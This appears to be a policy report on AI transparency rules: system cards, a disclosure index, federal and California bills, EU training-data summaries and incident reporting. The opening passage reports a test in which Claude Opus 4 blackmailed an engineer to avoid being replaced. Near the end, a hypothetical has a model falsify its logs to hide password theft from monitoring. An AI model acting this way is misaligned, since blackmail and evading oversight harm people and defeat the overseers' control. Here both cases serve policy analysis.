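Safety-focused advocates get far more from this card. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic also disclosed that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones, so it had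 released the model with stricter safeguards. No American law required Anthropic to publish either finding.

There are few pages on bias, and their main test of social bias is a standard multiple-choice benchmark. Some questions describe two people from different groups without saying which one did something wrong, and a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that it cannot tell. A model might pass and still treat people unfairly at work. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names, could publish an excellent score on such a benchmark without mentioning job applications. An advocate who wanted to know about hiring might learn more from two pages in the 2019 format, if the developer had tested the model for that use.

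### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their flagship models. Its researchers come from Stanford and several other universities, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, also led the work on the California Report. They give a company one point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover 15 areas, including data acquisition, model access and post-deployment monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

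The newest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The mean score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

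*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found 13 companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The companies also disclosed little or nothing about environmental impact. Most of these gaps matter more to advocates on present harms, although advocates on catastrophic risk also need figures on computing power. The largest American developers, including Anthropic, ranked in the middle, so a company can evidently publish a very long system card and still leave out much of what the index covers.

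In earlier editions, companies sometimes disclosed more when asked. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies. Meta ranked first and Amazon last, and the mean score was 37. The mean rose to 58 the following year, and developers revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. At least one developer earned a point on 96 of the 100 indicators that year. This weakens the argument that disclosure would ruin a business, though the companies that disclosed the most may have had the least to lose.

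The mean then fell by 17 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that tied for last. The rankings of the six companies scored in every edition are better evidence. Meta and OpenAI held the top two places among the six in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. Stanford HAI links these shifts to real changes in practice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

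The index has limits as a guide to policy. It measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's high score of 95 doesn't show that its model is safe, and Larkfield could earn points for describing an alarming hacking result. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company can offset silence about weapons tests with details about its supply chain. Each group of advocates would learn more from the scores on the topics it cares about than from the total.

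### A federal bill that covers both kinds of risk

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would direct the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to decide what developers must publish about their models and what they must file with the agency. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 26 March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

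The bill covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, or weights. A company that offers one has to comply if the model meets any of four tests:

- it performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that could seriously endanger security, the economy, consumers, civil rights or public health;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product;
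- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it.

Only the last of these resembles SB 53. If a company trained a model with a tenth of that computing power and put it into a chatbot with 12 million users, the federal bill would cover it but the California law would not. The federal bill also has no revenue threshold, so small developers would face much the same requirements as large ones. Small businesses would get guidance and a three-month grace period from penalties.

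Fully open-source models are exempt, but the bill does not define the term. Many developers let people download a model's weights but keep the training data secret. If the FTC counted such models as fully open source, the test based on downloads would apply to almost no one. Otherwise, few popular models would be exempt.

The bill lists what the FTC's rules must cover. Developers would have to summarise where their training data came from and whether they collect and keep data from users' conversations. They would also have to describe the training data's size and composition, the model's intended uses, its foreseen limitations and risks, their procedures for handling incidents, and the computing power they used. Developers would also have to report the model's performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks and the precautions taken in sensitive areas. These include nuclear, chemical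 and biological weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but also health, elections, policing, loans, housing, education, hiring, and information about vulnerable people such as minors.

The list includes hiring, which SB 53 would let Larkfield leave out. The bill also separately requires a description of "foreseen limitations or risks", and Larkfield could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the bias after seeing its model mark down applicants. That requirement would apply even though Larkfield might argue that its staff found the bias in their own tests and not on a standard benchmark. The required level of detail depends on rules that the FTC has not written.

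Developers could redact information to protect security or public safety or to comply with federal law. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not mention trade secrets as a reason for redaction. Beyer nonetheless told reporters that he did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The bill's text is compatible with that aim if the FTC asks only for summaries, but companies would probably want the protection in writing.

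A violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under existing law, so the FTC could use its usual powers and penalties. The agency would have to warn a company at least 14 days before acting. It would have a year to write its rules, which would take effect 90 days later, so developers might have no new duties until 15 months after the bill became law. The bill doesn't restrict the release of dangerous models or require independent audits or reports of individual incidents.

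### Who endorsed it, and what they would gain

*Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists three endorsers: Americans for Responsible Innovation, SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America. These groups have little in common apart from an interest in what AI companies do not disclose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, is probably the closest of the three to the safety-focused camp. Its spokesman Chris MacKenzie told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. The group would gain test results on weapons and cyberattacks, which companies now publish voluntarily, and a law that can cover a dangerous model regardless of its training cost. A race to the top is plausible only if customers or officials reward the companies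 that perform better. The fall in Meta's and OpenAI's rankings suggests that the pressure to improve has been weak so far.

SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, who worry that developers train models on their work, voices and faces. The bill's sponsors argue that artists know very little about training data and would benefit from a summary of it. The union could learn from a summary that a company had used film soundtracks, for example, but probably not which performers were on them.

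The nonprofit Mental Health America presumably cares most about the parts on health questions and vulnerable people. The rule on user data could matter just as much to its members, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell their employers or families. The bill would require developers to disclose whether they keep those conversations, but it would not stop them from keeping them.

The bill's three endorsements are few compared with SB 53's 54 registered supporters, but SB 53 also began with a short list of supporters. The Center for Democracy & Technology was not one of the three endorsers but was sympathetic. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, told Bloomberg Government that the bill would clarify and standardise what companies already publish, and that nobody should present transparency as an extra burden. TechNet, one of the business groups that had fought parts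 of SB 53, said it supported federal transparency rules in general.

Others in Washington were more critical. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC now at the Abundance Institute, thought companies might distrust rules written by an agency accused of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, said the bill seemed designed to create more lawsuits. The bill gives nobody a new right to sue, but Levine has a point, because several AI companies are already being sued over copyright and a published account of their training data could help the plaintiffs. Creators who support the bill may well see that as an advantage.

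### The four senators

In December 2025, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons wrote to eight companies about chatbots that had reportedly encouraged children to harm themselves or consider suicide. The companies were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, and two makers of companion chatbots, Character.AI and Luka. The senators asked for prompt and consistent disclosures whenever a company releases a model, and for long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing, according to the Office of Sen. Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025).

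They also connected the two sets of worries more directly than most advocates do. They wrote that if companies struggle with "relatively well-understood risks", one should doubt whether they can manage more complex ones. This inference is reasonable but not strong. A company may have known that its chatbot was bad for some teenagers and kept it running because it was popular, which would show poor priorities rather than incompetence. That would still be a reason to worry about how the company would handle a model that could help with weapons.

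Nine months later, the same four senators turned their requests into a bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act. The headline of Britt's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, called it legislation on "AI safety and transparency". Walter (2026), in *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*, reported that it would require companies to tell the public how they use user data, what safeguards they have and what risks their models pose. The FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure rules against certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported on 24 September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Like H.R. 8094, the bill relies on a consumer protection agency and has sponsors from both parties. Britt had previously sponsored several bills to protect children online, so her interest in model documentation came from child safety.

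### Whether anyone can compare the documents

Model and system cards are less standardized than nutrition labels, though the senators described them in their letters as the closest thing AI has to such labels. A shopper can compare two boxes of cereal because the law fixes which nutrients appear on the label and in what units. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, decide how to run them and describe the results in their own terms.

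An accurate test result can mislead readers who don't know how the test was run. Suppose that Larkfield's model takes over a simulated hospital network in 10% of attempts, and Larkfield reports that rate. A rival might give an equally capable model ten attempts and report the chance that at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A reader who saw only "10%" and "65%" would conclude that the rival's model was far more dangerous. Differences in time limits, tools, hints or the safeguards left on during testing can distort a comparison in the same way.

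The nonprofit Partnership on AI compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report that draws on consultations in 2024. The frameworks included the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and several international agreements. Most of them mentioned documentation but gave little detail about its content or format. The report recommended that standards bodies develop common documents for general-purpose models, partly so that people could compare models from different countries.

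H.R. 8094 would require developers to publish a readable version of their model documentation on their own websites, and the FTC to display similar information about every covered model in one place, in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then sort hundreds of entries by topic or find the blank ones without reading thousands of pages. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, but its law does not create a similar public database.

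A common format still would not make Larkfield's 10% comparable with its rival's 65%. The FTC would also have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, or at least make developers state them. It could also require all developers to run the same tests, but companies would then have a reason to train their models for those tests. Models also improve so quickly that a hard test may become useless within a year or two, and the annual review of the rules that the bill requires of the FTC may be too slow. Some of the most important tests are unsuitable for a public benchmark because their questions and answers would help someone make a weapon.

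Parents choosing a chatbot and hospitals buying software need to compare models, but a journalist, a prosecutor or a lawyer for an injured customer usually wants to know what one company knew about one model, and a single candid document can be enough for that. A standard form would also have been a poor fit for Anthropic's blackmail test, because its researchers invented the scenario themselves. The best rule might therefore require developers to run a short set of common tests under fixed conditions, with results broken down by group as Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and then to disclose any other serious problem they have found.

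## Training data disclosure and its supporters among creators and privacy groups

Training data is among the things AI companies disclose least. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required them to publish a summary of it, and the European Union has a similar rule. Artists, unions and privacy groups supported the California bill. Safety-focused groups seem to have paid it little attention until Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. That case could also endanger the laws on frontier models.

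### What each group wants to know

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books needs evidence before she can demand a licence fee or sue. But companies have a reason not to provide it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), quotes a finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, because they fear finding copyrighted or personal material in it.

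Privacy groups want to know whose personal information a company used, partly because a model can sometimes repeat a private email address or phone number from its training data. Researchers sent formal data access requests to businesses including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the replies dealt with training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

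Researchers who study bias want to know whom the training data represents. If developers train a medical imaging model only on older patients, it may miss life-threatening symptoms in younger ones. The hypothetical Larkfield model's bias against applicants with foreign-sounding names might come from training on past hiring decisions by prejudiced employers. A researcher could investigate this if the training data summary mentioned those decisions instead of only "text from the internet."

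A particularly strong example for child-safety groups is the child sexual abuse material that outside researchers found in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows this only because the researchers could inspect the dataset.

Safety-focused advocates would want to know whether a developer trained its model on hazardous material, such as research that could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it tried to filter that material out. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which works on both rights and safety, makes this argument most directly. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* describes removing certain data as probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether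 a company has done it. The paper may overstate the value of filtering, since a model with internet access can look up some of what its developer removed, but its point about outsiders is hard to dispute.

Creators and safety researchers need different amounts of detail about training data. A novelist needs a list of individual works, or at least of collections small enough to search. A safety researcher could manage with a few candid paragraphs on hazardous topics and how the developer filtered them.

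### What AB 2013 requires

Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2013 covers any generative AI system, free or paid, that a developer has released since the start of 2022 and makes available to Californians. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system also counts as a developer, and Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that retraining or fine-tuning can be enough. The law has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it applies to many companies that SB 53 does not cover.

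The text of California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. A developer must disclose:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose, what types of data they contain and roughly how many data points;
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers;
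- whether it cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and why;
- when it collected the data and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

The exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and national security or military systems available only to a federal entity.

The June 2024 version of the bill covered AI of every kind, including programs that only make predictions or score people. The California Labor Federation supported it because employers were using AI to decide whom to hire and how to rate their workers. The final law covers only generative AI, which includes Larkfield's general-purpose model but probably not a simple program that gives each job applicant a score. The change may have satisfied some of the bill's opponents. Of the eleven that had registered with the California Senate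 Judiciary Committee, five represented insurers, banks or land title companies, which rely heavily on scoring and prediction.

Legislators also removed a duty to give sample values from the datasets. The June version required "a description" of any cleaning, but a developer now has to disclose only whether it cleaned the data and why. This was a loss for safety researchers, because a description might have shown how a company screened out dangerous material.

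The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the Attorney General to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count the violations in one missing summary. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. The law also does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and the Attorney General had issued no guidance when the first summaries appeared.

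### Two summaries compared

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries around the time the law took effect. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is short and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's is longer and follows the order of the statute. Tyler Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* goes through Anthropic's summary item by item.

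| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, third parties, users who opted in, data made in-house |
| Named datasets | None | None |
| Size | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected | Some data may be protected, as is standard in the industry |
| Personal information | May be present; the company tries to reduce it | Present incidentally; the company has tools to obscure sensitive data |
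| Collection period | Began around 2018 | Varies by model; refers readers to system cards |

A developer can appear to disclose the size of its training data while revealing little. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 15,000 billion. If Anthropic uses a similar amount, describing it as "billions" is technically true but gives little idea of the scale. Johnston thinks the figure is too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million.

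Anthropic's answer on dates was worse. The company referred readers to each model's system card, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public model when he checked, and could not find the dates of first use anywhere. He also ran Anthropic's summary through an AI-writing detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated, and the file's title still contained the word "draft". AI authorship would not matter if someone had checked the content carefully, but Johnston doubts that anyone did. He still considers Anthropic's summary possibly the best from the large developers.

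A novelist would learn almost nothing useful from either document. Both companies disclose that they use public data and that some of it may be under copyright, but she presumably knew that already. Knowing that OpenAI's data collection began in 2018 wouldn't help her either, since the company could have collected a book from 1998 at any time after that. Popular AI suggests that a summary can give a creator a source and a collection period to check, but neither document names a source specific enough to search.

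Authors have learned far more from lawsuits, which revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from collections such as LibGen. The company faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. Johnston found no mention of the pirated collections in Anthropic's summary. He also found no clear reference to the printed books that the company had set out to acquire and scan, unless they count as data from third parties.

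The two summaries are no more useful to a safety researcher. Johnston wanted to know whether Anthropic had trained its models on virology or research into biological threats, but he could not find out from the summary. He partly blames the law, which requires dates of little interest but does not mention weapons research, child sexual abuse material or the steps that developers take to filter them out. His criticism is slightly too harsh, because the law does require developers to state the purpose of their data cleaning. If Larkfield removed papers on dangerous viruses, it would arguably have to mention this. But if it removed only duplicate web pages, it could disclose that without mentioning viruses, and readers would not know whether its training data included such papers.

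### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* lists copyright holders and privacy watchdogs among its intended readers. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template with three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer processed the data. The last part covers measures to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

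The most useful item for creators is a list of websites. A developer that has scraped the web must name the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies. A newspaper can check the list for its own address, and a safety researcher could look for sites that host virology papers. AB 2013 does not clearly require such a list. However, the template accepts approximate ranges for quantities, and Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the template is much weaker than the version it had proposed.

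The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for earlier models. Many companies did little in the first year. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, included a catch-all category for other datasets that the company acquires or generates in the course of its business.

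The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before fines became possible, although the newer GPT-5.5 had been out since April. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. One company's timing is weak evidence, but it suggests that a credible threat of fines matters more than a duty alone. California has made no comparable threat.

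AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that assesses the European summaries, describes them as vague, incomplete and hard to find, and its preliminary count found no summaries for 46 models. In a March 2026 article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), its researchers had already accused large developers of evading the rule.

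### xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI asked a federal court in California to block it. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. It argues that the law takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, violates its right to free speech by making it speak, and is too vague to follow.

The trade secret claim depends on how much the law requires. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". It has since added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Sokhansanj thinks it helps xAI that AB 2013 covers models from as early as 2022, whose developers could not have known they would have to disclose anything. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause that expressly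 lets developers redact trade secrets.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all complied without obvious harm, and xAI put its summary in the same document as its safety framework. California maintains that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. This defence is strong, but it creates a problem for creators. The less detail the state says it needs, the easier the law is to defend in court, but the harder it will be for the state to insist on more detail later.

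The free speech claim matters more for other laws. American courts judge compelled disclosures by one of several tests:

- Under the most lenient, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires the state to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest without going much further than necessary.
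- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law tailored closely to it, and few laws survive.

xAI wants strict scrutiny, and it has a precedent from another of Musk's companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports would force a company to express opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules were probably unconstitutional.

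AB 2013 looks different because whether a company licensed a dataset is a fact about its product, like an ingredient. xAI argues that the difference is smaller because legislators hoped the law would help reduce bias in AI, which xAI treats as a political question. Sokhansanj replies that the statute does not require developers to report on bias.

The district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law in early March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom".

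The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and the district court has paused the rest of the case.

### Why safety groups joined the case

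Nine organisations had registered support for AB 2013 with the Senate committee by June 2024, including the California Labor Federation, the Concept Art Association, Oakland Privacy and three Democratic Party bodies. None worked mainly on catastrophic risk. CAIDP also endorsed the bill that year, citing unfair results in employment, housing and lending, but it made its argument about weapons only later. The absence of safety-focused groups suggests that training data was not a priority for them, but it does not prove indifference, because the list is short and they were busy with SB 1047 in the same session.

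Two years later, several of them helped defend the law. On 22 July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, filed a brief with the Ninth Circuit on behalf of itself, 18 other organisations and ten individuals. They included:

- safety-focused or mixed groups, such as the Secure AI Project, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode;
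- child-safety groups, such as Fairplay and the Heat Initiative;
- privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project;
- the National Association of Voice Actors, for creators.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written about the long-term dangers of AI, signed as an individual. So did a legal strategist at the Future of Life Institute, although the institute itself did not.

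This alliance is broader than any earlier one around training data, but the signatories mostly defend the law with arguments that harms-focused advocates would choose. The brief describes California's interests as consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy. It mentions suicide, abuse images and biased medical software, but does not argue that the public needs to know whether a model was trained on information about weapons. Lawyers choose the arguments most likely to persuade a court, and California's legislators had not given catastrophic risk as a reason for the law. The brief is therefore better evidence of what safety-focused groups will sign than of what they care about.

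Their main reason, which Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* makes clearer, is that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought xAI would probably lose, but he compared the case to an existential risk because the probability was low and the consequences would be very serious.

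He may have understated the danger to the frontier laws. A training data summary mostly states facts, but a safety framework must explain how a company judges and manages a risk that experts disagree about, which is closer to the opinions that troubled the court in *X Corp.* The state could answer that a framework describes the company's own procedures, not its views on public affairs. But if the court gives companies a strong right against compelled speech, safety-focused advocates could lose more than creators do.

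Transformer notes that even a ruling for California could give companies a stronger basis for future lawsuits if the court applies intermediate scrutiny, as Bernal did, rather than the lenient test LASST prefers. In a separate brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute also supports the law, arguing that the public needs more information about systems that are becoming part of online life. Because the Institute defends free speech, its support makes it harder for xAI to present the dispute as one between free speech and regulation.

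### Bills that would give creators more

In February 2026, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act, which comes much closer to what the novelist needs. According to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026), developers would have to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights before releasing a model, detailing the copyrighted works they used. The bill would also cover models already on the market, and developers who failed to file would face fines. The register would keep the notices in a public database, but the bill would not make developers pay for the works.

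The Authors Guild, the Writers Guild of America, SAG-AFTRA and two music industry associations quickly endorsed it. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, did not, because its members disagreed over how hard to push for legislation. PYMNTS names no privacy or safety-focused group among the endorsers. Privacy groups would gain little from a list of copyrighted works. Safety researchers might gain more than they realise, because many recent virology papers are under copyright and a complete list would show whether a company had trained on them.

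AI companies strongly oppose these laws. They say that identifying tens of millions of works would be expensive and complicated, and they fear that disclosure would attract lawsuits. *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Those agreements help publishers large enough to negotiate them, but not individual novelists.

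In New York, the legislators Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, and the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reports that the American Innovators Network, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both bills in a June 2025 memo. The group argued that they would restrict open-source development and help the largest technology companies. The shared sponsors and opponent do not show that the same advocates campaigned for both bills.

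The largest show of support is for the most specialised measure, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. It had the backing of 131 organisations when it was introduced in the Senate on 18 November 2026, the day the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal. News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) describes them as news publishers, content industries, technology companies and others. As its name suggests, the bill is aimed at bots that hide what they are. If publishers could recognise an AI company's bot when it visited, they could block it or ask for payment before it copied anything, whereas a training data summary arrives after the copying. Knowing which bot had visited a newspaper would be much less useful to a safety researcher than to a publisher.

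### The Transparency Coalition

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported AB 2013 from early on, was one of the few groups to take a public position on both training data and frontier models in 2024. That August, its founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), wrote in *California SB 1047* that they had admired the original version of SB 1047 even though it did not address training data, their main subject. They liked its duty to ensure that models could not cause critical harm, and the state's powers to enforce it.

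By then, amendments had removed a proposed state agency and restricted the Attorney General's power to sue. The founders compared the result to holding an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill. This was a slight exaggeration, because the final bill also allowed penalties when a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. Unlike most of the bill's opponents, who thought it too strong, the founders objected that it had become too weak.

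The Transparency Coalition's founders supported AB 2013 because they linked careless use of training data to false output, misinformation and privacy violations, and the early SB 1047 because it might prevent disasters. They did not claim that one kind of disclosure would serve both purposes. The coalition also joined LASST's brief in 2026, where it described its aims as protecting children and families and answering a general demand for AI safety.

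Eleveld and Jaisimha still hoped that SB 1047, if passed, would be a foundation for later laws, but feared that legislators would treat a weakened bill as proof that they had dealt with AI. AB 2013 now carries a similar risk. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* traces such laws partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" about AI data. A novelist who reads OpenAI's summary can tell that California doesn't have them, but a legislator could reasonably believe that it does.

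## Public disclosure versus confidential reporting to government

Training data summaries are public, and creators mainly complain that they contain too little. But SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and their assessments of the risks from models they use in-house, to a state office that keeps both confidential. Some advocates want the public to see at least part of this information, while others accept confidentiality because they expect it to make the reports more detailed and honest. This disagreement only loosely matches the divide between harms-focused and safety-focused advocates.

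### The case for publishing

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has a model that helps users break into hospital networks. If Larkfield publishes the model's test results, a hospital can check its defences, a researcher can try to repeat the tests, a journalist can compare the results with the company's promises, and a patient's lawyer can quote them in court. None of them has to rely on a regulator, which may be short of staff, close to the industry or reluctant to embarrass the governor.

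Confidential reporting also limits important knowledge to very few people. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047 wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They feared that only AI companies and the most senior people in the American government might know about a system of world-changing capability, which they considered incompatible with a republic. They also thought the public could not deliberate about AI policy while even many experts did not know what companies were building. They were writing about advanced AI, but their argument resembles the complaint about concentrated power that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made in 2023.

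### The case for confidentiality

Publishing some details would help attackers. Suppose Larkfield's model breaks into a hospital's computers through an unknown flaw in a common program. The program's maker needs an exact description of the flaw, but if Larkfield published one, criminals could use it before hospitals had installed a fix. Publishing results from tests on biological weapons may be worse, because there may be no fix.

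Companies also object that reports could reveal trade secrets, such as how they trained a model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that incident reports may damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. The paper warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may even deter some developers from testing rigorously. Its ten authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, who knew these worries firsthand.

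Security is a strong reason to keep technical details confidential, at least until the flaw is fixed. It is a much weaker reason to hide that an incident happened, when it happened and who suffered. Trade secret claims are harder to judge because outsiders cannot see what a company is protecting. CalMatters (2025) describes such claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models.

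A company may write more frankly if it trusts officials to keep its report confidential, though this is hard to test. It may also leave out something embarrassing, since no journalist or former employee will read the report and notice what is missing.

### An incident report under SB 53

Suppose Larkfield's engineers use an unreleased model to maintain the company's software. On 3 March 2027 they discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring system that it is collecting passwords for hospital networks. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. The engineers decide that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident.

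Larkfield must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services by 18 March, 15 days after the discovery. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's deadline for the ordinary report would be 72 hours.

California's incident report can be very short. The form must ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The European Union's code of practice requires far more from the companies that sign it, including a timeline, the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties and an analysis of the root cause (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

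California's office must review Larkfield's report. The office or the Attorney General may then pass it to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after seriously considering trade secrets and security. The law does not require them to share it, although CalMatters expected legislators and the governor to receive the reports, possibly with redactions. A journalist who asks for a copy will not get one, because the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

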